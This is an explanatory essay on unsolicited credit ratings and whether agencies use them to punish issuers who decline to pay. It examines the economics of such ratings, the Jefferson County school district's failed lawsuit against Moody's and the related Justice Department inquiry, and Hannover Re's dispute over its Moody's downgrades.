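# Unsolicited Ratings: Retaliation or Discipline by Certifiers

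## What an unsolicited rating is and what it means to call one too low

A credit rating is a published opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay its debt in full and on time. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, have long held over 90% of the market. The borrower usually requests the rating and pays for it. An unsolicited rating is one that an agency publishes without that request or fee. Borrowers sometimes call such ratings hostile. A Colorado school district alleged in court that Moody's had marked it down for refusing to buy a rating, and the German reinsurer Hannover Re made a similar allegation in the press. The agencies defend the practice as a service to investors. *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2013) gives some support to both views. It argues that an agency free to publish unsolicited ratings can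 charge higher fees, and that under some conditions it also rates more strictly.

### How agencies make and sell a rating

Raymond McDaniel, then president of Moody's, described the ordinary rating procedure in testimony for a February 2005 hearing, published in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Role of Credit Rating Agencies in the Capital Markets* (2006). An issuer, meaning the company, government or other body that sells the debt, requests a rating. A manager assigns a lead analyst and a back-up, who rely heavily on public filings and audited accounts and may ask the issuer further questions. The issuer can choose whether to share confidential material. The lead analyst writes a memorandum, a committee debates it and votes, and Moody's tells the issuer the result. An issuer with new and relevant information can appeal. The process generally takes four to six weeks. Moody's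 then monitors the debt and can change the rating through the same committee procedure.

Moody's has 21 grades, from Aaa down to C. Most of the letter grades are subdivided by number, so A1 ranks above A2 and A2 above A3, and each step is called a notch. The grades rank debts by expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the share of the money that lenders would then lose. A 2% chance of default with a 60% loss, for instance, gives an expected loss of 1.2%. Baa3 is the lowest investment grade, and everything from Ba1 down is speculative grade, or junk. Moody's also publishes an outlook (positive, stable, negative or developing), its view of where the rating may move over the next 12 to 18 months, and keeps a watchlist of ratings under formal review. Historically, about 66% of the ratings on the watchlist moved in the direction indicated. An agency can therefore give the market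 bad news about an issuer without changing the grade.

A lower grade costs the issuer money because lenders want more interest when they expect larger losses, and because some lenders cannot treat junk debt like other debt. At the time of the hearing, many American institutions had investment guidelines that relied partly on ratings, and a capital rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers to discount junk bonds more heavily than investment-grade ones. A one-notch drop from Baa3 to Ba1, into junk, can therefore drive away buyers who would not mind a drop from A2 to A3. Issuers could hardly go without a rating either. In a 2004 survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, which represents corporate treasurers, 87% of organisations with debt said their lenders required a rating from at least one of the four agencies that the SEC then recognised.

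The fee is small next to these stakes. Compuware, a Detroit software company, was borrowing about $500 million at the end of 1999. Moody's billed it $225,000 for an initial rating, while S&P charged $90,000 and another $25,000 a year, according to a *Washington Post* article by Alec Klein that the Senate Banking Committee reprinted. An extra quarter of a percentage point of interest on $500 million would cost $1.25 million a year.

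### Who asked, who paid and who supplied information

S&P's 2007 policy, which Fulghieri and colleagues quote, defined unsolicited ratings as those published "without the request of the issuer or its agent". This definition depends only on who asked for the rating, not on who paid or whether the issuer ever spoke to the analysts. People who write about these ratings often treat these questions as one. According to one trade-press report, *Moody's discloses unsolicited ratings*, a solicited rating "implies" that the issuer is giving the agency financial information beyond its public disclosures. James Kaitz, head of the treasurers' association, told the Senate that unsolicited ratings need a label because they rest on public information only.

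Requesting a rating, paying for it and giving the agency confidential information do not always go together. On McDaniel's account, an issuer can request and pay for a rating without supplying anything confidential. Kathleen Corbet, then president of S&P, said that an unsolicited rating did not rule out discussion with the issuer, and the Association of Corporate Treasurers (2007) reported a policy of delaying publication when the issuer needs more time to take part. Northern Trust, a Chicago bank, complained to the SEC that agencies had billed it for ratings it had never requested, and that it had sometimes paid to preserve goodwill. Fitch told the committee that it sends no bills for unsolicited ratings. Egan-Jones, a small agency whose customers are investors, takes no money from issuers and counts all its ratings as unsolicited. An issuer can also request an assessment, pay for it and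 supply information without any rating being published. *Solicited versus Unsolicited Ratings* (Gibert, 2018) describes the confidential preliminary assessments that Moody's and S&P sell, after which the borrower decides whether to seek a public rating.

These distinctions matter when an issuer complains of a low grade. The issuer can correct a grade that is low because the analysts lacked information by talking to them, at no charge, but talking will not help if they were holding out for a fee.

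### Spatt's puzzle

Agencies charge issuers because investors are hard to charge. Once a rating is public, any investor can use it free. An investor who finds one bond unrated can also buy another, but the issuer has no such choice about its own bond. Charging issuers seems to work only if those that do not pay go without a rating. In the speech *Regulatory Issues and Economic Principles* (2005), Chester Spatt, then the SEC's chief economist but speaking for himself and not the Commission, asked why any company would pay if an agency also rates companies that do not.

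Suppose a good rating saves an issuer $400,000 in interest compared with having no rating. The issuer will pay any fee up to that amount. But if the agency is going to publish the same rating anyway, the issuer gains nothing by paying, so the agency can't charge anything. Spatt noted that this is true whether or not the free rating costs the agency anything to produce, though a cost would make the puzzle worse.

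Spatt said that, to an economic theorist, the most natural solution would be that the free rating is less favourable. Suppose a paid rating would save an issuer $400,000 in interest compared with having no rating. If the free rating saves it only $250,000, the paid one is worth another $150,000. If the free rating is so poor that it adds $100,000 to the interest bill, the issuer will pay up to $500,000 to replace it, which is more than it would have paid if it were unrated. Spatt used the game theorists' word "punish" for this, and added that a punishment can be credible even if it is rarely used. He also gave a more benign explanation, that an agency without access to "soft information", which does not appear in published accounts, may have to group together companies that differ. He did not think this settled the matter, because it doesn't explain why the agency rates such companies at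 all, or why a company that trusted the agency would withhold the information. A shortage of management time may be why some companies withhold it. Some give that reason, according to an article from the Association of Corporate Treasurers, though the article also includes the reply that they would be giving another agency the same information anyway.

Agencies say they issue unsolicited ratings to cover the market. Corbet told the senators that S&P rates without a request when market interest is meaningful, which depends largely on the size of the issue, and when public disclosure can support the analysis. Stephen Joynt, the chief executive of Fitch, argued that disclosure good enough for investors to reach their own conclusions must be good enough for a knowledgeable agency. Corbet also said that entry into new markets and asset classes largely starts with unsolicited ratings. This suggests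 a commercial motive that does not depend on punishing issuers, since free ratings advertise an agency where it is not yet well known. Gibert builds her model on this idea. Not every agency has felt a duty to cover the market. An S&P managing director once said that 100% of its ratings were done on request, according to American Banker's *Moody's to rate, evaluate deals without official issuer request*, at a time when Moody's was willing to rate, unasked, issuers it had never rated before. Rating and Investment Information, a Japanese agency at the 2005 hearing, could not name any unsolicited rating it had issued.

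Issuers give a different account. Kaitz testified that they often feel compelled to take part in, and pay for, a rating they never sought. He said he was appearing himself because none of his members would risk their bond rating by doing so. Klein's article describes letters that Moody's sent to European companies from the late 1980s, saying that it planned to rate them, inviting them to participate, and adding that public information would suffice if they declined. W. Bruce Jones, by then a managing director at Egan-Jones, said that "the implied threat was there". Jones worked for a competitor, and Kaitz spoke for the people who pay the fees, so neither is neutral. Such a letter does what both sides claim, since it extends coverage and also gives the recipient a reason to buy a rating.

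### What "too low" can mean

The complaint that unsolicited ratings are too low can mean three things. It can mean that they average below other issuers' solicited ratings (the group gap), or that the same issuer would have received a better rating had it paid (the payment gap). It can also mean that a rating is below what the issuer's credit quality warrants. The term "downward bias" is best kept for this last meaning, but usage varies. Gibert applies it to the payment gap, and Spatt applied it to a shortfall against solicited ratings "for the same firm".

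In a hypothetical example, a strong issuer that deserves A2 buys a rating, while a weak issuer that deserves Baa2 buys none and receives an unsolicited rating from the agency.

| What the agency does | Strong issuer, paying | Weak issuer, not paying | Weak issuer, had it paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades everyone accurately | A2 | Baa2 | Baa2 |
| Adds one notch for payers | A1 | Baa2 | Baa1 |
| Takes two notches off non-payers | A2 | Ba1 | Baa2 |

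With the accurate agency, there is a group gap of three notches, but nobody has a grievance because the weak issuer gets the grade it deserves and would have got the same grade by paying. When the agency inflates its customers' ratings, a payment gap of one notch appears even though the unsolicited rating is still correct. The solicited ratings are too high, which harms the investors who rely on them. Unsolicited ratings are biased downward only when the agency marks down issuers that don't pay, and in this example the weak issuer also loses its investment grade.

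To a weak issuer, an agency that flatters issuers who pay looks much like one that punishes those who don't, because in either case a fee buys a better grade. The issuer can feel coerced, with some reason, even when its rating is accurate. It also cannot easily prove which kind of agency it is dealing with, since nobody observes the grade a non-paying issuer would have received if it had paid.

Unsolicited ratings can also be higher on average than solicited ones. In Gibert's model the agency always reports honestly, but a borrower that has bought a confidential assessment can keep a bad result private, and the agency promises not to rate it uninvited. If enough weak borrowers do this, those left to receive unsolicited ratings are the stronger ones. She argues that this fits governments, whose unsolicited ratings are higher on average. For banks, whose unsolicited ratings are lower, she argues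 that this selection may not explain the whole difference.

Researchers have three main explanations for cases where unsolicited ratings are lower than solicited ones. The punishment hypothesis is that agencies mark issuers down for not paying. The self-selection hypothesis is that weaker issuers are less likely to request a rating. The limited-information hypothesis is that agencies grade cautiously when they have only public information.

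Self-selection corresponds to the accurate agency in the table, and punishment to the one that takes notches off. Limited information is harder to match to a single agency. If analysts only pool issuers that look alike on paper, as in Spatt's benign reading, their grades may be right on average but too low for the better issuers in the pool and too high for the worse ones. If they lower every such grade for safety, the grades are biased downward even though no one wants to punish the issuers. The flattering agency fits none of the three explanations, although it also produces a gap between the groups. An average difference therefore does very little to show why ratings differ, so researchers have looked instead at how issuers with the same grade perform afterwards.

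### How common unsolicited ratings have been

Fulghieri and colleagues collect widely varying estimates of how common unsolicited ratings are. Poon (2003) found them for 323 of 595 international issuers that S&P rated between 1998 and 2000, or 54% (printed as 53%). Bannier, Behr and Güttler (2010), using a more comprehensive international data set, found that 20% to 30% of all ratings issued from 2000 to 2005 were unsolicited. Gan (2004) estimated about 22% for ratings on new American issues between 1994 and 1998. Fulghieri and colleagues found about 10% in S&P's data for 2004 to 2011. Moody's told the *Washington Post* in 2004 that less than 1% of its ratings were unsolicited, and Fitch said that more than 95% of the companies it rated had agreed to pay.

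These figures are not directly comparable, because Poon counted issuers and the others mostly counted ratings. Moody's at that time rated more than 150,000 securities from about 23,000 borrowers, an average of between six and seven each, so a company with one unsolicited rating affects a count of ratings much less than a count of issuers. The figures also depend on which markets were studied, if Corbet was right that agencies use unsolicited ratings to open new markets and issue few in developed ones. Gan had to use the fees that issuers paid to infer which ratings were solicited, because agencies did not usually disclose this before 2004.

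Moody's may also have had a narrower category in mind. When it announced that it would start marking unsolicited ratings, a Moody's executive told the magazine CFO that the firm was prepared to identify "non-participants", a category based on whether the issuer supplied information rather than whether it requested the rating. A count made on that basis could leave out issuers that Moody's approached and that then cooperated. The estimate also came from a company under criticism for the practice. The most recent of these figures ends in 2011, so none of them shows the share today.

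Even an exact count of unsolicited ratings would not show how often agencies pressure companies to pay. Corporate officials and bankers told Klein that unsolicited ratings look rare because companies that are approached usually agree to pay rather than risk a weak rating. If they are right, successful threats go uncounted, so a share of 1% could mean either that agencies seldom threaten companies or that the threat nearly always works.

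## Jefferson County's 1993 bond sale and the case against Moody's

The Jefferson County School District in Colorado did not hire Moody's to rate the $110 million of bonds it sold in October 1993. Moody's commented on the district's debt anyway, while the sale was under way, and the district sued, alleging retaliation. Nobody has established whether Moody's retaliated. Two federal courts rejected the district's claims without deciding why Moody's had published its comments, but they explained how far American law protects a rater accused of retaliation. The US Justice Department investigated the agency from 1996 to 1999 and brought no antitrust case, though Moody's later pleaded guilty to obstructing the inquiry.

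### The morning of 20 October

School districts had only recently gained a real choice of rater. Most public borrowers needed two ratings, and Moody's and S&P dominated the business for years, so few borrowers could leave either one out until Fitch pushed into the market, according to Walsh (1996) in *Intense Scrutiny Taking Its Toll On the Municipal-Bond Industry*. Colorado's lieutenant governor, who had been state treasurer in the early 1990s, told Walsh that a number of districts had bypassed Moody's because it charged more or rated more strictly, and that Moody's had rated them anyway. Moody's therefore had business to lose in Colorado, which may have given it a motive to retaliate, while the districts had a reason to avoid a strict rater.

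In September 1993, Jefferson County, the largest school district in Colorado, decided to refinance part of its debt by issuing new bonds at a lower interest rate. It hired S&P and Fitch and gave Moody's no current financial information. Moody's still had a rating on some of the district's 1985 bonds, according to *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 1997). Walsh reports that the district chose not to tell Moody's about the new issue until the day before the sale, when it sent an overnight letter asking the agency to remove its rating on an older issue.

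The bonds went on sale on 20 October, and investors soon placed orders for nearly all of them. Less than two hours into the sale, Moody's published an article in Rating News, its electronic service for subscribers and news agencies. It wrote that nobody had asked it to rate the bonds but that it would do so after the sale, and that the outlook on the district's general obligation debt, which a district backs with its taxing power, was negative. Dow Jones repeated this within minutes. According to the district, new orders then stopped, several buyers cancelled, and it had to offer a higher interest rate to complete the sale. The district put its net loss at $769,000, or about 0.7% of the amount borrowed.

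Hiring Moody's would probably have cost far less. The Salt Lake City schools paid the agency $7,000 to rate a $15 million issue, according to Walsh. At that rate, Jefferson County's fee would have been about $51,000, a fifteenth of the alleged loss. This is only a rough estimate, because fees don't necessarily rise in proportion to the size of an issue, but a finance officer who expected such a loss would have had good reason to pay.

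In the article, Moody's attributed the negative outlook to "ongoing financial pressures", due in part to the state's past underfunding of schools and in part to Amendment 1, which Colorado voters had added to the state constitution in November 1992. The amendment required a vote before property taxes could rise. It was unclear whether this covered taxes levied to repay general obligation bonds, and a lawsuit over another district's taxes was pending. In the meantime, Moody's was treating such bonds as if a limited tax backed them.

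### Moody's reply

Moody's denied trying to "ambush" the sale. In a statement that Education Week reported in May 1996, it said it had learned of the offering only on the morning the bonds went to market. It already rated the district's older debt, and Amendment 1 had created uncertainty for customers who held the district's bonds, so it believed it owed existing and future bondholders an analysis. The agency also defended its refusal to drop the old rating, saying that removing a rating at a borrower's request would violate its commitment to give the market independent information.

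Much of this reply is plausible. An overnight letter sent the day before the sale would probably have reached Moody's only on the morning of the sale, and a warning published afterwards would have been useless to investors who had already bought. The district complained that the latest financial information Moody's had from it was more than a year old. But the main reason Moody's gave for its warning was a legal problem that also affected other Colorado districts, and Moody's could analyse it without the district's latest accounts.

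An agency can still hold an honest opinion and choose to announce it at a damaging moment because the borrower hired a competitor. The case for retaliation would be much weaker if it turned out that Moody's also published similar warnings during bond sales by Colorado districts that had hired it, but no court ever weighed such evidence.

### Why the courts treated the outlook as protected opinion

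The district sued in October 1995, claiming that Moody's had published a damaging falsehood and intentionally interfered with its existing and prospective contracts. Judge William Downes ruled for Moody's on these claims in May 1996 and issued his written order in April 1997. The federal Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit affirmed the order in 1999 in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc.*

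Both courts decided the case on a motion to dismiss, where a judge asks whether the plaintiff could win if all the facts in its complaint were true. The courts therefore assumed, without finding, that Moody's had acted to retaliate and that its article had caused the loss. The case doesn't prove that Moody's retaliated or that it didn't, because that question never went to trial.

The main precedent was *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), in which the US Supreme Court considered a newspaper article accusing a wrestling coach of lying under oath. The Court held that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, does not protect every statement that a speaker calls an opinion. Someone who says "In my opinion, John Jones is a liar" implies facts that may be false. The article implied that the coach had lied under oath, and transcripts of his testimony could show whether he had.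 An opinion on a matter of public concern still has full protection if it neither states nor implies anything that a plaintiff could prove false.

The district did not dispute what Moody's had written about Amendment 1 and school funding. It argued that the words "due in part" implied other, unnamed problems. It also argued that the article implied both that the district was not creditworthy and that Moody's had based this view on current information.

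The Tenth Circuit found that none of this was definite enough to disprove. Creditworthiness depends on many factors, and two analysts with the same accurate information can weigh them differently. One might stress the legal uncertainty and another the rising value of local property. The unnamed financial pressures could have been anything from inflation to labour costs. To win, the district would have had to name a particular pressure, show that a reasonable reader would have understood Moody's to mean it, and prove that Moody's was wrong about it. The district also could not rely on the age of Moody's information, because it did not claim that the information was out of date on the two factors Moody's had named.

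On this reasoning, a vague criticism is safer for the rater than a precise one. If Moody's had published a wrong figure for the district's cash reserves, the district could have disproved it. The court recognized this problem and said that the same phrases might lose their protection if Moody's had combined them with specific factual claims. It compared the agency to a lawyer who sells opinions on who owns a piece of land. If such an opinion had "materially false components", the seller could not escape liability just by calling it an opinion.

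A borrower therefore still has a remedy if its rater gets its debts or revenues wrong, but little recourse if the rater has the facts right and grades it harshly out of spite. Neither court discussed a rater that publishes a lower grade than its own analysts think is deserved, although that would be the clearest form of punishment.

### Why a retaliatory motive did not change the result

The district also argued that, even if the article was protected, its interference claims concerned conduct, namely a pattern of publishing negative ratings at chosen times to punish borrowers who hired other rating agencies. The Tenth Circuit answered by citing *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which the Supreme Court barred a public figure from recovering damages for emotional distress over an offensive parody that no reasonable reader would have taken as fact. Speech remains protected even when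 the speaker acts from hatred. If a bad motive were enough for liability, protection would depend on what a jury thought of the speaker's reasons, and people with honest criticisms might keep quiet.

The Tenth Circuit also doubted that Colorado law supported the district. A plaintiff had to show that the interference was "improper". Motive was one factor, but Colorado courts had found neither a lawful strike nor ordinary commercial persuasion improper. The court acknowledged that neither case involved protected opinion.

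Shortly before the May 1996 ruling, the district had asked to add antitrust claims, seeking triple damages of at least $2.3 million. It alleged that Moody's used unsolicited ratings to keep competitors out of the market. Downes refused to allow the claims. Drawing on cases that let companies lobby the government even when they aim to hurt a competitor, he concluded that protected opinion deserved the same immunity. He also relied on a Pennsylvania court's decision that a law school could not sue the American Bar Association under antitrust law for stigma caused by the association's published views. But a higher court had upheld that decision on other grounds, and the U.S. Department of Justice had argued in a brief in the same case that the First Amendment does not "trump" antitrust law merely because a restraint of trade works through speech.

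The Tenth Circuit reached the same result by distinguishing the antitrust cases the district cited. In one, an engineers' association had used its ethical code to stop members from bidding against each other on price. In another, a newspaper had refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a competing radio station. In a third, a professional association had issued an inaccurate safety report that undermined a competitor's product. The court said that speech in these cases had been part of a wider course of conduct, whereas the district complained only of the article. It held that the First Amendment "does not allow antitrust claims to be predicated solely on protected speech."

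The safety report is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because it too was a harmful assessment published by a body that people trusted to judge quality. But the report was inaccurate, whereas the district had not identified anything false in Moody's article.

The ruling did not exempt rating agencies from antitrust law. *The First Amendment's red line between the expressive and commercial realms* (Szóka, 2025) points out that publishers have never had such an exemption, in a discussion of *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case unrelated to the agency. A borrower would have a better claim if it could show that a rater had done more than publish, such as demanding a fee under threat of a bad rating. The district's proposed complaint mentioned threats to publish, but Downes found no allegation that Moody's had done anything to the district itself except publish an unfavourable opinion.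 A threat can work without being spoken, so a borrower may have nothing more to allege.

Other courts have protected published ratings. When Orange County, California, sued S&P's parent company, a federal court held that ratings were constitutionally protected speech and not financial advice, according to FindLaw's *Independent Role of Rating Agencies Affirmed*. Compuware, the software company that Moody's had billed for a rating, later sued the agency for breach of contract and defamation. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that even on the contract claim the court required proof of "actual malice", which means publishing something knowing it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

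Protection is weaker for ratings that only a few people see. In 2009 Judge Shira Scheindlin of New York let investors sue over ratings on notes that banks had sold privately to a group of buyers. In her view, such ratings were not "matters of public concern" (Insurance Journal, 2009). Her ruling would not have helped Jefferson County, because Moody's had published its outlook to the whole market.

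### The Justice Department inquiry

By March 1996 the Justice Department was investigating Moody's. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probes Rating Tactics at Moody's* reported that the inquiry focused on unsolicited ratings and on whether the agency had unfairly pressured borrowers to hire it. A Moody's spokesman called such pressure "unthinkable" and said the inquiry centred on certain practices in rating asset- and mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans. The two descriptions differ on how closely the inquiry concerned borrowers like Jefferson County.

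On 6 March the department's Antitrust Division served Moody's with a civil investigative demand, a subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. The next day a Moody's employee destroyed documents that the demand covered. The company then certified that it had handed over everything. The criminal charge, *United States of America v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2001), alleged that at least one other executive knew or should have known of the destruction and did not tell the Division before Moody's certified this.

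Moody's itself reported the destruction in April 1998, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*. The month before, the Antitrust Division had urged the SEC to make agencies disclose which ratings were unsolicited, arguing that these might be less accurate. The Division closed its inquiry in 1999 without bringing an antitrust case. Moody's pleaded guilty to one count of obstruction on 10 April 2001, according to the Justice Department's *Moody's Investors Service Inc. Pleads Guilty to Obstruction of Justice* (2001). It was fined $195,000, below the maximum of $500,000. Prosecutors agreed not to charge any of the company's staff over the obstruction.

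Moody's called the destruction "an isolated incident" in its *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2001), a filing for its shareholders. On the day of the plea, it also announced the resignations of three senior executives, including the head of the group that rated public borrowers. The company's *John Rutherfurd, Raymond W. McDaniel and Debra Perry to Assume Direct Responsibility* (2001) gave no reason for the resignations, but the NZ Herald's *Moody's Investors Service plead guilty* linked them to the case.

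The plea proves that someone at Moody's tried to keep documents from antitrust investigators and that the company wrongly certified that it had produced them all, but it does not prove that Moody's had coerced borrowers. The charge describes the inquiry only as one into "debt securities ratings services", without mentioning unsolicited ratings or Jefferson County. It also does not describe what the documents contained, and people destroy documents that are merely embarrassing as well as incriminating ones.

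The destruction still makes it reasonable to be more suspicious of Moody's. It also makes the closure of the inquiry weaker evidence of innocence, because the investigators never saw everything they had asked for. But they learned of the destruction before they closed the inquiry, so they had a chance to look for the missing evidence elsewhere.

### Other public borrowers

Companies such as Hannover Re have accused raters of similar retaliation, but some of the most useful comparisons with Jefferson County involve other public bodies. The Douglas County district, also in Colorado, was preparing a $30 million bond issue when it decided not to use Moody's, which had already downgraded it. An official told Walsh that Moody's "said they were going to issue a rating anyway." The district paid more than $100,000 for insurance that guaranteed repayment to investors and gave the bonds an automatic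 AAA rating. Walsh dates this to 1991 but attributes the downgrade to a tax-limitation amendment. If he means Amendment 1, which voters approved in November 1992, the date is too early.

Moody's downgraded Douglas County before the district turned the agency down, so the downgrade can't have been punishment for that decision. The district was avoiding a rater whose opinion it disliked. An unsolicited rating would have given investors a critical view that the district had chosen not to buy. It would also have put pressure on the district, which spent a large sum to protect its bonds from a poor rating.

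The Alaska Student Loan Corporation accused Moody's more directly. GlobalCapital's *Alaska* reports that the corporation had chosen S&P and Fitch to rate a new bond issue and asked Moody's to withdraw its ratings on bonds from 2002 and 2003, so the dispute dates from 2003 or later. Moody's put the existing bonds on watch for a possible downgrade. Sheila King, the corporation's finance director, called this retaliation and said that nothing in the bonds' cash flows justified it. She said Moody's would have charged $50,000 to rate the new issue, $15,000 more than either competitor. Moody's replied that it had to make sure a rating was right before withdrawing it, and one of its executives called King's accusation "100% untrue". Moody's soon confirmed the triple-A rating and then withdrew it.

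Alaska therefore kept its top grade until Moody's stopped rating the bonds, and King did not report a loss like Jefferson County's. If Moody's was right that agencies commonly review a rating before withdrawing it, such a review is also an ordinary precaution. But Moody's eventually withdrew the rating as Alaska had asked, although it had said in the Jefferson County dispute that dropping a rating at the borrower's request would violate its commitment to investors. The two cases may have differed in ways that justified different treatment, but the Alaska case makes it harder to believe that Moody's had a firm rule against such withdrawals.

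A toll road in Orange County, California, fared better with its unsolicited rating. In 1995 Moody's rated $1 billion of its debt investment grade. The officials in charge had not hired the agency, which rated the debt because investors were worried about it. Their finance director told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had pressured him and that he had received the rating free. Moody's did not reserve unsolicited ratings for borrowers it wanted to hurt, though the toll road might still have received a higher grade as a paying customer.

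## Hannover Re and the rating it refused to buy

Hannover Re is a German reinsurer, a company that sells insurance to other insurers. Like the Orange County toll road, it first received a free rating from Moody's that it found acceptable. Over the next five years, Moody's lowered the rating by five notches while its staff kept trying to sell Hannover a paid one. The company's chairman refused to pay, and its finance chief thought Moody's first approach was blackmail. But the two agencies Hannover did pay also lowered their ratings, one of them for much the same reason as Moody's. Moody's also began to view Hannover more favorably before it had received any fee.

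### From Aa2 to Baa1

Most of what is known about the dispute comes from Alec Klein's *Washington Post* article of November 2004. In mid-1998 Moody's wrote to Hannover that it had decided to rate the company at no charge and looked forward to the day when Hannover would be willing to pay. Wilhelm Zeller, the chairman, wrote in the margin that the company needed to act. Hannover was already paying six-figure sums each year to both S&P and A.M. Best, a leading rater of insurers, and it told Moody's that it saw no value in another rating. Herbert Haas, then the finance chief, recalled a Moody's official telling him that paying "could have a positive impact" on the grade. On reflection, Haas decided that it was just business. S&P was ahead of Moody's in rating German insurers, and signing up Hannover would help Moody's catch up.

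Within weeks Moody's published a financial strength rating, which grades an insurer's ability to pay claims. The grade was Aa2, one notch below S&P's, and Haas was relieved. In July 2000 Moody's changed the outlook to negative, and about six months later it cut the rating to Aa3. In autumn 2001 Zeller ran into a Moody's official at a conference in Monte Carlo and met him the next day. The official pressed him to buy a rating and pointed out that the analyst who had covered Hannover, a man the company disliked, had left. Zeller declined. Two months later Moody's cut the rating by two notches, to A2.

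In December 2002 Moody's put the A2 rating under review, suggesting that Hannover had too little capital for its fast-growing premiums. At some point Haas urged Zeller to "bite the bullet and pay", but Zeller refused on principle. On 25 March 2003 Moody's cut the rating by another two notches, to Baa1, and Hannover's debt rating by three notches, to junk. The shares fell 10% within hours, reducing the company's market value by about $175 million.

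Moody's told Klein that a rating cost corporate borrowers between $50,000 and $300,000. The fall in Hannover's market value was nearly 600 times the top fee, though it was a paper loss for shareholders, not money that Hannover paid out.

### The money that other reinsurers owed Hannover

Moody's declined to discuss Hannover with Klein, but it had published its reasons. One was leverage. Hannover carried a lot of debt and insurance business relative to its capital. The other was the size of its reinsurance recoverables, which are the payments a reinsurer expects from other reinsurers that have taken on part of its risk. If they fail to pay, it still owes its customers in full. Hannover's recoverables were €6.3 billion at the end of September 2002, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Reinsurance Firms Ratings Drift Lower* (2003).

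In a press release on the day of the cut, Hannover Re (2003) answered that 89% of this money was due from companies that S&P rated A or higher, so a loss was "extremely improbable". The other 11%, roughly €690 million, was due from companies with lower ratings or none. Hannover's shareholders' equity, which would have to absorb any loss, had grown to only about €2.5 billion by late 2004. S&P was also downgrading large reinsurers that same month, which made the 89% less reassuring.

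Outside analysts doubted that the cut was justified. Damien Regent of UBS wrote that nothing new had become public to warrant a three-notch downgrade, and Christopher Hitchings of Commerzbank said that Moody's was missing some of the security in Hannover's balance sheet. Moody's had only public information about Hannover, so if Regent was right, it changed its mind without new facts. An agency can do that if it comes to think that an old risk matters more.

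Hannover's main argument was that S&P and A.M. Best, which saw its confidential plans and reserves, rated it much higher than Moody's did. They did, but both were becoming less confident. Three weeks after the Moody's cut, S&P lowered Hannover from AA to AA-. ProgramBusiness' *Standard & Poor’s Cuts Hannover RE Ratings* (2003) quotes an S&P analyst citing the group's "high exposure to reinsurance recoverables", the risk that Hannover had just dismissed. The day before, A.M. Best had put its A+ rating under review for a possible downgrade, according to Insurance Journal's *A.M. Best Places Ratings of Hannover Re, Subsidiaries Under Review* (2003). By April 2004 that rating had fallen to A. Klein's article mentions neither downgrade and says only that the two agencies continued to rate Hannover highly, which was true.

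S&P's analyst also mentioned that Hannover's ability to raise money was constrained, and the Moody's downgrade may have constrained it further. But the downgrade can't have started S&P's doubts, because S&P had put Hannover on CreditWatch, its watchlist, in October 2002, nearly two months before Moody's began its own review. When that review began, Hannover Re (2002) told investors that S&P and A.M. Best had both "recently confirmed" their ratings, and did not mention CreditWatch.

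Confidential access did not always help Hannover either. The company said that insiders could see the "exceptionally high quality" of its reserves, the money set aside for future claims. In April 2003 S&P cut the rating of one of Hannover's American units from A to BBB+, partly because the unit's reserves were deficient (PropertyCasualty360, *S&P Downgrades Hannover Re Unit*, 2003). S&P still described the group as a whole as strongly capitalised.

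### Other reinsurers in the spring of 2003

Losses and falling share prices were hurting the whole industry. On the day it downgraded Hannover, Moody's put Munich Re, a larger German reinsurer, under review, and it later cut that company's rating by two notches, from Aa1 to Aa3. Insurance Journal's *Moody’s Lowers Munich Re Rating to ‘Aa3’* attributes the cut to a sharp fall in capital. S&P was at least as severe, lowering Munich Re four notches, from AAA in September 2002 to A+ by August 2003, according to Insurance Journal's *S&P Lowers Munich Re Ratings to ‘A+’* (2003). A two-notch cut was therefore not unusual that spring. Hannover itself attributed its downgrade to Moody's "negative stance towards the entire insurance industry", which is evidence against the idea that Moody's had singled it out.

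However, the gap between Moody's and the other agencies on Hannover was unusual. After their spring cuts, Moody's and S&P had equivalent ratings on Munich Re (Aa3 and AA-), but their ratings on Hannover were four notches apart. In March, Moody's also cut SCOR, a French reinsurer, to Baa2, which was two notches below S&P's rating but level with Fitch's. When S&P and A.M. Best downgraded the German insurer Allianz, Moody's left its ratings unchanged. A gloomy view of the industry can explain why Moody's cut Hannover's rating, but not why that rating ended up so far below S&P's.

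This comparison would be a good test of punishment if we knew which of the four companies paid Moody's, but Hannover is the only one known to have refused to pay. PropertyCasualty360 describes the other agencies' ratings of SCOR as comprehensive, "unlike Moodys", which suggests that SCOR did not give Moody's confidential information. Neither that article nor the reports of Munich Re's and Allianz's ratings mention whether those companies paid.

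### Moody's relents

Moody's raised Hannover's outlook to stable in October 2003. A week later, S&P still had a negative outlook on Hannover's Bermuda subsidiary, according to Claims Journal's *S&P Affirms Hannover Re Bermuda ‘AA-’ Ratings* (2003). Moody's raised its outlook again in April 2004, to positive. Hannover Re (2004) responded that the rating was still unsolicited and based only on public information, so Hannover had paid for neither improvement.

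In December 2004, three weeks after Klein's article appeared, Moody's put the rating under review for an upgrade to A3. PropertyCasualty360's *Moody's Upgrade Possible For Hannover Re* attributes the review to Hannover's reduced operating leverage and increased equity. The publicity may have led Moody's to act sooner, but the outlook had already been positive for eight months. The upgrade followed in 2005. Insurance Insider's *International News Digest* (2005) reports that Moody's also raised the debt from junk (Ba1) to investment grade (Baa2).

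Agencies usually rate an insurer's subordinated debt below its financial strength, because policyholders are paid first. Hannover's subordinated debt was probably already at Ba1 in March 2003, which would mean Moody's had widened the difference between the two ratings from two notches to three. With a two-notch difference, the debt would have been rated Baa3, which is still investment grade. S&P rated the same debt A, five notches above Ba1. In December 2004 Moody's said it would probably reconsider the size of the difference, and the upgrade brought it back to two notches.

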